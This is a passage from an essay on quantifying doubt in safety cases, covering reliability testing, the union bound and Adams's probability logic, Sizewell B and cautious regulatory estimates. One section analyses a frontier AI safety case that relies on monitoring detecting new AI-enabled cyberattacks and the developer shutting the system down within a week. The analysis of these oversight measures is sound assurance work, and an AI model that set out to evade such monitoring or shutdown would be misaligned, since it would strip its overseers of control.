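S is a ratio, so a small mismatch can have a large effect if it involves a rare type of demand. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests, which support a pfd of about one in a thousand at 95% confidence if the shares match. They then suppose that the third type is ten percentage points more common than expected and the fifth type ten points less common.

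| Type of demand | Tests | Share of tests | Share in operation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 |

The formula gives a limit 51 times higher than before. An exact calculation gives a limit about 40 times higher, or a pfd of one in 25. The third type now accounts for a tenth of all demands, and six tests provide almost no evidence about it.

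Fortunately, fixing this takes relatively few extra tests. With 300 extra tests of the third type, the limit rises by a factor of only 2.3. With 300 extra tests of every type, it doesn't rise at all, provided no type is more than ten percentage points more common than expected. Engineers mainly worried about very rare events need even fewer. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that giving each of 50 rare types at least five tests would take no more than 250 extra tests, on top of about 4,600.

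Engineers shouldn't declare a mismatch harmless just because it is small. They have to work out how it would affect the claim, and doing so may help them decide which tests to add.

Other idealised assumptions, such as the independence of test demands, have to be handled separately. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation and derive conservative limits on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) after a test with no failures, so engineers no longer have to assume independence.

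The engineers can replace the assumption that the oracle misses no failures with the weaker assumption that it misses at most one in a hundred. If it misses them at random, they need about 4,650 clean demands instead of 4,603. But if the oracle misses one failure in a hundred because it cannot detect late shutdowns, and this software's fault is that it shuts down late, the oracle will miss every failure. The weaker assumption is useful only if the one-in-a-hundred limit holds for the kinds of failure this software might have.

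For a proof, the engineers can weaken the claim as well as the assumption. The assumption that the specification is exactly right is hard to believe, and a single error could make the claim of fault-free software false. They might instead assume that any errors in the specification affect fewer than one demand in ten thousand. The proof would then support a pfd below one in ten thousand, still ten times better than they need.

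### Refusing good systems

The bound can lead to a worse decision only if the regulator's limit lies between the actual doubt and the bound. With a 1% doubt about the assumptions and a q of 0.1, this range is narrow, from 1.09% to 1.99%. With a 10% doubt about the assumptions, it runs from 1.9% to 10.9%. A regulator who accepts at most a 5% doubt would refuse a system in this second case, although its actual doubt is less than half the limit.

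A refusal doesn't remove the risk. The reactor may keep running with its old protection system, or the grid may have to get its electricity from another source with its own dangers. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strongest forms of precaution because, in the cases that matter, every option creates some risk, including doing nothing.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), the best-known account of how cautious estimates distort decisions, examines how American agencies estimated the cancer risk from chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency deliberately looked for a plausible upper limit on each risk. For example, it estimated the greatest risk to any individual by assuming that someone spends their whole life at the most polluted spot, never leaving even to go to school.

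One pessimistic assumption may be reasonable, but a series of them can produce an absurd estimate. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the assessors use twice the expected value for each one, their estimate is 32 times the expected risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention an analysis of a dry-cleaning fluid in which using two values for each of three factors gave estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

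The slack in the conservative bound is much more limited, since it cannot exceed the doubt about the assumptions. But it can add to other caution in the same safety case. Suppose the right figure for the doubt about the assumptions is 1% and q is 0.1, but the engineers round the doubt up to 5% and set q to 1. They will report 5.95% doubt about the claim when their actual doubt is 1.09%. ONR warns safety case writers against this kind of accumulation.

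### Working on the wrong doubt

Bounds can also mislead engineers about what to fix. With α at 1% and a 1% doubt about the assumptions, the test contributes 0.99% to the bound and the assumptions contribute 1%. If q is 0.1, the assumptions contribute only 0.1% to the actual doubt, so more testing would help far more than another review of the assumptions, even though the bound gives the two nearly equal weight.

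Engineers can make the same mistake when choosing which assumption to check. Suppose they see a 2% chance that the oracle is faulty and a 5% chance that the mix of test demands is unbalanced. A faulty oracle would make the claim false nine times in ten, but an unbalanced mix would do so only one time in twenty. If the two problems never occur together, halving the doubt about the mix lowers the bound by about 2.5 percentage points but lowers the actual doubt about the claim by only 0.1. Halving the doubt about the oracle lowers the bound by only 1 point but lowers the actual doubt by 0.9. Engineers who try to lower the bound as fast as possible will wrongly start with the mix.

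Nichols and Zeckhauser describe regulators misranking chemicals because they overstate some risks more than others. If chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look 2.5 times as dangerous as A. Overstating both risks by the same factor would at least keep them in the right order.

### When only the newcomer is judged at its worst

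The distortion is most serious when a regulator compares a new system with an old one and applies the bound only to the new one. Suppose an assessor uses years of operating records to estimate a 5% doubt that the old protection system meets the target. For the new system, the bound on doubt is 10.9%, but the actual doubt is 1.9%. A regulator who compares 5% with 10.9% will keep the old system, even though it is more than twice as likely to miss the target.

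Nichols and Zeckhauser found the same imbalance in the treatment of chemicals. A manufacturer had to show that a new product was safe, while products already on sale were presumed safe until someone showed otherwise. It is also harder to predict how people will use a new product, so assessors have more room for pessimistic assumptions. They may not assess the products it would replace at all.

The paper gives the example of a choice between two chemicals. A year's exposure to chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, B is ten times as dangerous as A. But B's overall risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, so choosing A to be safe doubles the risk of cancer.

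The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it does not show how often regulators make such mistakes. Nichols and Zeckhauser call it an open question whether cautious estimates have increased or reduced risk overall. In the case they examine most closely, the agency's estimates exaggerated the danger of benzene in petrol relative to that of lead, which could have blocked a worthwhile limit on lead, although the limit went ahead. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the American workplace safety agency questioned the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious.

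### The regulator's reply

A nuclear regulator could answer that accepting a bad protection system is a worse mistake than refusing a good one. Refusing a good system loses money and time, and perhaps some safety if the old system is worse, but a bad system could contribute to a nuclear accident. The regulator would then be reasonable to refuse many good systems to keep out one bad one.

How strict the regulator should be depends on the loss L from accepting a system whose claim is false and the loss M from refusing one whose claim is true. Accepting is the better choice if doubt × L is less than (1 − doubt) × M, that is, if the doubt is below M / (L + M). If L is 49 times M, the limit is 2%. The system with an actual doubt of 1.9% would just pass, but it would fail if L were 99 times M, which would lower the limit to 1%.

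The regulator has then already allowed for the greater harm of an accident by setting a strict limit, so using 10.9% instead of 1.9% would allow for it twice. Nichols and Zeckhauser make the same point with fire insurance. Many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. They can choose to pay extra for safety without exaggerating the chance of a fire.

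That answer works if the regulator can trust the figure of 1.9%, which depends on an estimate of 0.1 for q. The developer wants a licence, so it has an incentive to argue for a low value. If q is actually 0.5, the doubt is 5.9%, about three times as high. A regulator who doesn't trust the estimate can insist on the bound. The developer then has to find better evidence for the assumptions instead of arguing about what would happen if they were false.

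I find this a better defence of the bound than the harm accidents cause, but regulators may also have less admirable reasons for preferring to refuse. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the American drug regulator worries too much about approving a harmful drug compared with withholding a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Patients harmed by an approved drug are easier to identify than those a withheld drug would have helped.

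Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to report a range of estimates with a probability for each, and policymakers to decide how cautious to be. They admit that at some steps nobody knows enough to judge those probabilities objectively, so they suggest asking several experts for subjective ones. A regulator who insists on the bound is trying to avoid relying on that kind of judgement.

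## What happens when an argument has many assumptions?

So far, A has stood for all the assumptions together, and the engineers have given a single figure for their doubt about it. Few people could judge a long list of assumptions all at once. Engineers can more easily give a separate doubt for each one, such as the oracle, the mix of test demands and the testers' records. They then have to combine these doubts into the probability that at least one assumption is false, which is the figure used in the bound.

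Suppose that among 1,000 projects like theirs, 10 have a faulty oracle and 20 have an unbalanced mix of test demands. Then between 20 and 30 projects have at least one false assumption. The total is 30 if no project has both problems and 20 if every project with a faulty oracle also has an unbalanced mix. If five projects have both, the total is 25, because adding 10 and 20 counts those five twice.

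The same reasoning works for any number of assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ:

P(not A) ≤ P(not A₁) + P(not A₂) + … + P(not Aₙ)

Mathematicians call this the union bound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, use it to carry doubt up through a safety case and call it the sum of doubts. The bound is exact if no two assumptions can be false together, and too high otherwise. The assessor can use it without knowing how the assumptions are related. As before, each doubt should be the one that remains after seeing the evidence.

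Fréchet's inequalities, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give both limits in terms of confidence. If the assessor's confidences in the assumptions are c₁ to cₙ, then:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(A) ≤ the smallest of c₁, …, cₙ

The lower bound on confidence in all the assumptions together is 100% minus the sum of the doubts about each one, or zero if that is negative. The upper bound is the confidence in the weakest assumption, because nobody can be more confident in a whole list than in its weakest item. With confidences of 99% and 98%, confidence in both assumptions together is between 97% and 98%.

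The engineers can use the sum of the doubts as the doubt about A in the conservative bound, since a higher doubt about A can only raise the bound. Their doubt about the claim is then at most α plus the sum of their doubts about the individual assumptions.

### Twenty small doubts

Suppose the reactor engineers have twenty assumptions and a 1% doubt about each. The doubts add up to 20%. If the assumptions are independent, the engineers can use the product rule and multiply their confidences, which gives 0.99^20 = 0.818 and a total doubt of 18.2%. If the assumptions are either all true or all false, the total doubt is only 1%. With α at 0.01, the conservative bound changes with the total doubt.

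| How the twenty doubts are related | Doubt about the assumptions | Bound on doubt about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No two assumptions can be false together | 20% | 20.8% |
| The assumptions are independent | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| The assumptions are all true or all false | 1% | 1.99% |

Independence means that learning one assumption is false would not change the engineers' doubt about the others, which is often hard to believe. A careless team might build a poor oracle and also test the wrong version of the software, so anyone who discovers the first problem should worry more about the second. When one failure makes another more likely, the product rule overstates the total doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three premises. The sum of doubts gives 55% confidence in all three and the product rule gives 61%, but the actual figure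 is 76% because the premises support one another.

The product rule can also err dangerously by overstating confidence. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Multiplying these 1,000 probabilities gives about 37% confidence that every ticket will lose, even though one must win. Adding the 0.1% doubts gives 100% doubt, which is correct because two tickets can't both win. A safety case could have a milder version of this problem if a team has a fixed number of hours for checking, because time spent on the oracle leaves less for the test demands.

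When the doubts are small, the product rule lowers the total only slightly. With twenty assumptions, each doubted at 1%, it lowers the total by 1.8 percentage points, and someone has to justify the independence it requires. If the engineers treat independence as one more assumption, a doubt of just over 2% about it cancels the reduction. The difference matters more with larger doubts. Twenty doubts of 5% add up to 100%, while the product rule gives 64%.

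Whichever rule the engineers use, they can have very little doubt about each assumption when the list is long. To keep the total doubt about twenty assumptions to 1%, they would need an average doubt of about one in 2,000 for each. Probably no one could judge a test oracle that precisely.

### Adams's theorem

Logicians have a more general version of the same result. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. So the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. This theorem is part of the philosopher Ernest Adams's probability logic, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it in 1966.

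The conservative bound is this theorem applied to two premises: A, that the assumptions are true, and "either an assumption is false or the claim is true". Together they entail the claim. The second premise is false only if the assumptions are true and the claim is false, which has probability α × P(A). Adding the probabilities that the two premises are false gives α × P(A) + P(not A), the same formula the engineers got by setting their unknown probability to 1.

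The theorem also covers arguments with several levels, where the conclusion of one step is a premise of the next. The assessor can add up the doubts about the premises at the bottom of the argument and any doubts about the steps themselves.

In general, knowing only how much doubt there is about each premise isn't enough to justify an upper limit on doubt about the conclusion that is smaller than the sum of those doubts. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, some possible set of beliefs makes doubt about the conclusion equal to that sum. If the sum is over 100%, the conclusion could have no chance of being true. So an argument that needs 100 premises, each with a 1% doubt, doesn't guarantee its conclusion any chance of being true.

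### When one premise can replace another

In 1975, Adams and Levine looked for a way around this limit in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. They noticed that people who reason from many uncertain premises usually have more premises than they need, so the conclusion can still hold if some are false. Their refinement gives a premise less weight when others can take its place.

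A premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and whose removal would break the argument. Only groups with no unnecessary members count. The weight is 1 if removing the premise alone breaks the argument, 1/2 if the smallest group has two members, and 0 if the premise belongs to no such group. Doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises, each multiplied by that premise's weight.

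The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four premises, p, q, r and s. The conclusion is that p is true and at least one of q and r is true.

| Premise | Doubt | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/11 | 1 | 1/11 |
| q | 2/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| r | 2/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| s | 4/11 | 0 | 0 |

The plain sum is 9/11, which would leave very little confidence in the conclusion. Dropping the irrelevant premise s lowers it to 5/11, and applying the weights lowers it to 3/11.

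The weights of 1/2 work because q and r can undermine the conclusion only if both are false. The chance of that can't exceed the smaller of their two doubts, which can't exceed their average. When the doubts differ, the smaller one gives a tighter limit. With a 2% doubt about q and a 10% doubt about r, the weights add 6% to the total, but Adams and Levine show that 2% is enough. Halving the doubt about r wouldn't improve the worst case, because r could still be false whenever q is.

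Similar reasoning applies to larger groups of assumptions. Suppose a claim about a plant requires at least 15 of its 20 temperature sensors to be accurate, and the engineers have a 1% doubt about each sensor. The claim is false only if at least six sensors are inaccurate. Among 1,000 such plants, we would expect 200 inaccurate sensors, and each plant where the claim is false has at least six of them. So we would expect the claim to be false in at most 33 plants, which limits the doubt about the claim to 3.3%. If the claim required all 20 sensors to be accurate, the limit would be 20%.

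Adams and Levine give the example of a telephone survey of 1,000 people, with a 2% doubt about each answer. If everyone claims to be a Democrat, the doubt about the conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats could be as high as 100%. But the doubt about the conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats is at most 20%, however the errors are related. That doubt would be far smaller if the errors were independent, so people's confidence in such surveys depends largely on independence.

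Engineers might want to check that 20 computers are all running identical software by comparing them in pairs. If they use 19 comparisons that link all the computers, with a 1% doubt about each, the chance that the software isn't all identical is at most 19%. Using all 190 comparisons lowers that limit to 10%, because if any computer had different software, at least 19 of the comparisons would be wrong. Simply adding the doubts for all 190 comparisons ignores this redundancy and gives 190%, which is useless as a limit even though the extra comparisons are useful evidence.

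When an argument needs every premise, as safety cases often do, all the weights are 1 and the refinement changes nothing. Engineers can benefit from the refinement only if they find redundant support or choose a claim that remains true when some premises fail.

### A safety case about AI and cyberattacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both the sum of doubts and the product rule to part of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The case follows a published template and argues that the system lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. Developers can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the part analyzed in the paper relies on noticing new attacks after release and quickly shutting the system down.

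The claim is that it takes at most seven days to detect a new type of attack made possible by AI and take the system offline. It rests on three subclaims, which are supporting claims one level down:

- Monitoring detects all new types of cyberattack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the case's main safety claim becoming false.

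Each subclaim has its own evidence and a sideclaim, a statement of the conditions under which that step of the argument is sound. A fourth sideclaim covers the step from the three subclaims to the seven-day limit. Barrett and colleagues gave invented confidence values to the resulting seven components.

| Part of the argument | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
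|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Step to the seven-day limit | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. The product rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17, or about 0.2.

A result of 0 also hides improvements. When Barrett and colleagues supposed that the developer had resolved an objection to the monitoring, which raised the 0.6 to 0.85, the product rose from 0.17 to 0.25. Summing the doubts would still give 0, because the total doubt would fall only to 1.25.

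Because the values are invented, neither result shows how safe any AI system is. It is more useful to work backwards from the confidence a decision-maker might want. For 95% overall, each of the seven components would need about 99.3% if all were equal, whichever rule the developer used. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard, and these seven components are only a small part of the case. If a complete case had 70 essential components, each would need about 99.93%.

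That is a demanding use of a method Bloomfield and Rushby intended mainly for less critical systems, where engineers may accept lower confidence to save effort. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a different argument, perhaps with several lines of support for the same claim, might do better.

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby looked at the example again and noticed that the three subclaims form a sequence. The developer can update the safety case in response to an attack only after detecting it, and removal depends on both earlier steps. For a sequence like this, the chain rule of probability gives the confidence in all three steps:

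P(detection) × P(update given detection) × P(removal given detection and update)

The subclaims don't need to be independent. Their wording already includes the conditions, as in "within five days of detecting an attack", so Bloomfield and Rushby treat the estimates of 0.81 and 0.56 as conditional probabilities. The product of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 then equals the confidence in the whole sequence, 21.8%. They leave out the fourth sideclaim; including it would bring the confidence back down to about 17%.

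The result is exact only for combining those three numbers. Each number is the product of two confidences, and multiplying them does assume that the evidence for a subclaim is independent of the evidence for its sideclaim.

### What entailment guarantees

Barrett and colleagues make two mistakes in deriving the rules. They don't affect the arithmetic, but they do affect what the results mean.

The probability that at least one premise is false equals the sum of the doubts about each premise when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two premises can be false together. Barrett and colleagues write instead that the two are equal when the doubts are independent, and that the probability is otherwise lower. Two independent doubts of 10% give a 19% probability that at least one premise is false, while two mutually exclusive ones give 20%. They also list independence among the assumptions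 behind the lower limit on confidence, but the limit holds without it. A reader who believed them might stop using the sum when the premises turned out to be related, which is when it is most useful.

The second mistake is more serious. Barrett and colleagues say that the premises together entail the claim, and conclude that the probability of the claim equals the probability that all the premises are true. But entailment works in one direction. In Assurance 2.0, the method they were using, Bloomfield and Rushby require the premises to "deductively entail" the claim, so the claim must be true if they are. It may also be true if they aren't. The correct statement is therefore:

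P(claim) ≥ P(all the premises are true)

An equality requires the premises to be necessary for the claim as well as sufficient. Barrett and colleagues state this assumption, but it is false in their own example. Suppose monitoring takes two days to detect an attack, the developer updates the safety case in three, and the system goes offline a day later. The first subclaim is false, but the whole process takes six days and the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues point out that a faster update could leave more time for taking the system offline.

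The gap between the two sides of the inequality, which is the slack from the previous section, could be large here. If the developer met the seven-day limit in 30% of the cases where at least one premise was false, confidence in the claim would be 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.83, or about 42%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a common way of making an outcome look unlikely. Someone lists the stages that supposedly have to happen first, gives each a probability and multiplies them together. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance.

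Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky on three mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. They don't condition each probability on the earlier stages having gone well. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so they treat unnecessary stages as necessary. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look impossible.

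The 17% is a lower bound on the confidence in the seven-day limit. It is the probability of finishing within a week in one particular way, with detection in one day, an update in five and removal in one. Someone who takes 17% as the actual confidence is mistakenly reading the inequality as an equality, which gives every other way of finishing within a week a probability of zero.

By the chain rule, multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the right probability for all the stages together if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. Kaufman agrees that people can misuse this method. Yudkowsky's most scornful example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance of being revived after cryonic preservation.

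A low number also means something different in a safety case than in a forecast. A forecaster who gives 2% thinks the outcome probably won't happen. An assessor who reports confidence of at least 17% is giving a lower bound, so the claim may still be likely. If a regulator needs 95%, the assessor hasn't shown enough confidence, and the regulator can reasonably ask for a better argument.

### Why a more thorough case can score worse

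Under both rules, adding even a slightly uncertain premise lowers the calculated confidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that safety cases with more claims therefore tend to score lower, even if the extra claims come from being more thorough.

Suppose two teams assess the same reactor software using the same test. One lists five assumptions and the other lists twenty, and there is a 1% doubt about each assumption. Adding the doubts gives 5% for the first team and 20% for the second. A regulator who looked only at these totals would prefer the first team's case, although the second team may have worked harder to find what could go wrong.

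Whether the higher figure is justified depends on where the fifteen extra assumptions came from. If the first team relied on them without writing them down, its 5% was never a valid limit, and the second team's case looks worse because that team stated more of its assumptions.

The second team may instead have divided the same assumptions into smaller pieces, such as by replacing "the oracle misses no failures" with five statements about different kinds of failure. If the original doubt was 1% and the five problems can't occur together, the new doubts should average 0.2%. But people may be reluctant to write down such small numbers. If they give each piece 1%, the total rises to 5%, although they have learned nothing new about the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby answer a similar objection to a different rule by saying that an assessor's confidence in the pieces should change to match the division.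 It should, but assessors who make middling guesses aren't consistent enough to do this.

Some of the extra premises may also be backups. In the encyclopedia's example, p and q are enough to establish the conclusion, and their combined doubt is 3/11. Adding r as an alternative to q raises the plain sum to 5/11, even though a second source of support doesn't weaken the argument. Adams and Levine's weights keep the limit on the conclusion's doubt at 3/11.

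If a licence depends on the score, the developer has a reason to list fewer assumptions or merge several into one. Opponents of the system have a reason to list more, and Yudkowsky warns in the passage Kaufman quotes that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages. Either side can change the score without learning anything about the system, but the developer's tactic is more dangerous because reviewers are unlikely to check an assumption that nobody wrote down.

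Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the calculated confidence by hand, partly to give credit for arguments that take many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are ad hoc and subjective. The main reason to trust the calculated figure was also that it was a lower limit, and it may no longer be one after assessors raise it.

A regulator could instead require every team to include a catch-all assumption that nothing else is wrong with the argument. A team with a short list should doubt this assumption more than a team that has looked harder. If the first team assigns it 16% doubt and the second assigns it 1%, both teams could have a total doubt of 21%. A developer who left out fifteen assumptions would then have to explain why it had so little doubt about the catch-all.

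Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They found that the calculated confidence in the main claim was always very low and depended little on how the argument worked. They now prefer rules based on how the premises support the claim. They would still use both old calculations to find places that need investigation, since the results are sensitive to weak premises and to the number of premises.

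## How does doubt about a claim become a probability of failure?

Suppose the reactor engineers are 98% confident that the pfd is below one in a thousand. The people who calculate the risk of the whole plant can't use that statement as it stands, because they need a single probability of failure to multiply by the number of times the reactor will need its protection system.

To get a single number, an assessor can make a second worst-case assumption. To bound the doubt, the assessor supposed that the claim is false whenever one of its assumptions is false. Now the assessor also supposes that the system always fails if the claim is false. So if the pfd isn't below one in a thousand, as claimed, the assessor counts it as 1.

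### Sizewell B

Bishop and colleagues describe how the problem came up during the licensing of Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The reactor has a primary protection system that runs on software and a simpler secondary system built from hardware. The plant's safety case originally required the software to have a pfd no worse than 0.0001. The evidence included the quality of the development process, tests, and static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Nuclear experts could not agree that this evidence supported 0.0001 with high enough confidence.

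The experts then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant, including what they could claim for the hardware. They found that a pfd of 0.001 for the software would be enough, partly because the hardware could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the system on that basis. Large-scale statistical testing, done only after the reactor was licensed, supported 0.001 with high confidence.

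At one stage, the argument seems to have been roughly that we are reasonably confident the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0001, so claiming only 0.001 is cautious enough for us to treat that claim as true. Bloomfield and colleagues had seen the same reasoning in real safety cases.

Nobody had said what level of confidence "reasonably confident" meant. If it meant 99%, there was a 1% chance that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) was worse than 0.0001, and nothing in the argument limited how much worse. British operators already had to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A study group that advised the regulator after the licensing considered asking operators to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" too, but nobody had adopted the idea by 2011.

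### Adding the doubt to the claim

Bishop and colleagues worked out when the Sizewell argument is valid. Let y be the pfd in the claim and x the assessor's doubt about the claim. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the system then fails on a random demand with probability y at most. With probability x the claim is false, and the system then fails with probability 1 at most. So:

P(failure on a random demand) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

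A single confidence figure is consistent with many detailed opinions about the pfd. The bound comes from the worst of these, a two-point distribution that gives probability 1 − x to a pfd of exactly y and probability x to a pfd of exactly 1. Every other opinion that fits the figure gives a lower probability of failure, so the result is safe to use in the plant's risk calculation, even though no engineer believes that a protection system either fails once in 10,000 demands or fails every time.

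The bound can also be very high. With 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.0001, the bound is 0.0101, and 0.01 of that comes from the 1% doubt. This bound is about a hundred times the claimed pfd and ten times what Sizewell B needed.

The table shows how much confidence an assessor needs in order to use 0.001 as the probability of failure.

| pfd in the claim | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% |
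| 0.0005 | 99.95% |
| 0.0001 | 99.91% |
| 0.00001 | 99.901% |
| 0 (the system never fails) | 99.9% |

Making the claim stronger barely helps, since going from a pfd of 0.0001 to perfection lowers the required confidence by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Because x and y play identical roles in the formula, the doubt must always be smaller than the final figure. For a final figure of 0.00001, an assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express that much confidence, or be believed if they did.

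The engineers with 4,603 clean demands and a 1% doubt about their assumptions had a bound of 1.99% on their doubt about the claim. If they put that into the formula with a y of 0.001, they get 0.0209, or about one failure in 48 demands. This uses the worst case twice, by assuming that a faulty oracle makes the claim false and that a false claim makes the system fail on every demand. Both could happen together, since an oracle that passes everything would pass a system that always fails, but very few faulty oracles pass everything and very few reactors have software that always fails.

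### How much of this is real risk?

Some of the increase is justified. The plant's risk calculation needs the average of all the possible pfds, weighted by how likely the assessor thinks each one is, and a few high values can raise that average a lot. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an assessor who thinks 0.003 is the most likely pfd. With a wide spread around that value, the average came to 0.01, even though the assessor was still 67% sure the pfd was below 0.01.

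They found the same thing among the experts in their experiment who were about 90% confident in a pfd below 0.01. Those experts' opinions implied an average pfd of about 0.01, right at the limit. Someone who knew only the 90% figure would have to use the worst-case formula, which gives 0.109. So the possibility of a higher pfd did affect the experts' average, but the worst case overstated that average about elevenfold.

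The exaggeration can be larger. An assessor with the uniform prior is 99% confident in a pfd below 0.001 after 4,602 clean demands. Her probability that the next demand will fail is then one in 4,604. If she reports only the 99% and the 0.001, a colleague who applies the formula gets 0.011, about fifty times as high. The clean demands had practically ruled out a system that always fails, but her colleague can't tell that from the two numbers.

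If an assessor could show that the claim isn't wrong by more than a factor of 100, a false claim of 0.0001 would mean a pfd of at most 0.01. The assessor would then need only 91% confidence in the claim, rather than 99.91%, to use 0.001. However, such a limit is difficult to defend.

### What fifty clean demands change

Testing can replace this kind of argument, because even a short test reveals a very unreliable system. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident before testing that the pfd is at most 0.0005. The formula gives 0.010495. The system then handles 50 realistic demands without failure, as judged by a perfect oracle.

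The worst case is now a pfd between 0.0005 and 1. A system with a pfd of 1 would have failed on the first demand, and a pfd only slightly above 0.0005 would do little harm. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 systems have a pfd of exactly 0.0005 and the other 100 have a higher one. The table shows what happens for different values of the higher pfd.

| pfd of the 100 worse systems | How many of them survive 50 demands | Probability that a surviving system fails on the next demand |
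|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000500 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.000505 |
| 0.02 | 36 | 0.000573 |
| 0.002 | 90 | 0.000514 |

Fifty demands without a failure lower the bound on the probability of failure from 0.010495 to 0.000573. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst-case distribution after a test without failures always has just two points, and they find the second by maximising the probability of failure. Here it is about 0.02, or one failure in 50 demands. A system that fails this often is bad enough to matter but still has a 36% chance of passing the test.

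After a short test, the assessor can have much more doubt about the claim and still use 0.001 in the plant's calculation. Without any testing, the assessor would need 99.95% confidence in a pfd of 0.0005. After ten clean demands, 99% confidence is enough, because the bound is 0.000852. With 90% confidence, it takes about 100 clean demands, after which the bound is 0.000891.

The confidence must come from something other than the test, such as the development process or static analysis. Engineers who are 99% confident because of their 4,603 demands can't count 50 of those demands again to lower the bound.

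Doubt about the test itself can also undo most of the gain. Suppose that after the 50 demands there is still a 1% doubt about the oracle. If the assessor supposes that a faulty oracle means a system that always fails, the probability of failure goes back up to 0.0106, slightly worse than before the test. But a faulty oracle only makes the test worthless. If the assessor's earlier reasons for trusting the software still hold, the bound with a faulty oracle is the original 0.010495, and the overall figure is:

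0.99 × 0.000573 + 0.01 × 0.010495 = 0.00067

This is a sixteenth of 0.0106. To use it, the assessor has to argue that a bad oracle is no sign of bad software. That won't be true if, for example, both came from the same faulty specification.

### Believing that there may be no faults

This bound never falls below 0.0005, however long the test goes on. After 1,000 clean demands it is 0.000504, and after a million it would be practically 0.0005. The assessor was 99% confident that the pfd was no higher than 0.0005 but did not say how much lower it might be, so the worst case puts all of that 99% at exactly 0.0005.

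Bishop and colleagues think a real expert would find this too pessimistic. After a very long run without failures, most people would conclude that the pfd is far below their original figure. The expert could say more at the start, for example by giving a probability that the pfd is below 0.00001. But people are poor judges of such extremes, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish a pfd of 0.00001 from one of 0.00003.

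Evidence that the software has no faults is easier to imagine. If a program does a simple job, has a simple design and has passed formal verification, an engineer might say there is some chance that it is fault-free. Bishop and colleagues therefore let the expert give a probability p₀ that the pfd is exactly zero. Before any testing, the bound becomes x + y − xy − p₀y, which hardly differs from the original. The benefit appears as the software handles more demands without failing. These figures from their tables all start with 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0005.

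| Clean demands | No stated belief in fault-freeness | 10% belief | 50% belief | 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010445 | 0.010245 | 0.010045 |
| 10 | 0.000852 | 0.000802 | 0.000599 | 0.000398 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000521 | 0.000318 | 0.000118 |
| 100 | 0.000537 | 0.000484 | 0.000278 | 0.000080 |

The limit disappears if the assessor gives any nonzero probability to the system being fault-free, because a fault-free system survives every demand and any other system eventually fails. But a small initial probability has little effect until the system has survived many demands. An assessor who starts at 10% reaches only about 15% after 1,000 demands without failure. After 10,000, the probability is about 94% and the bound has fallen to 0.00003.

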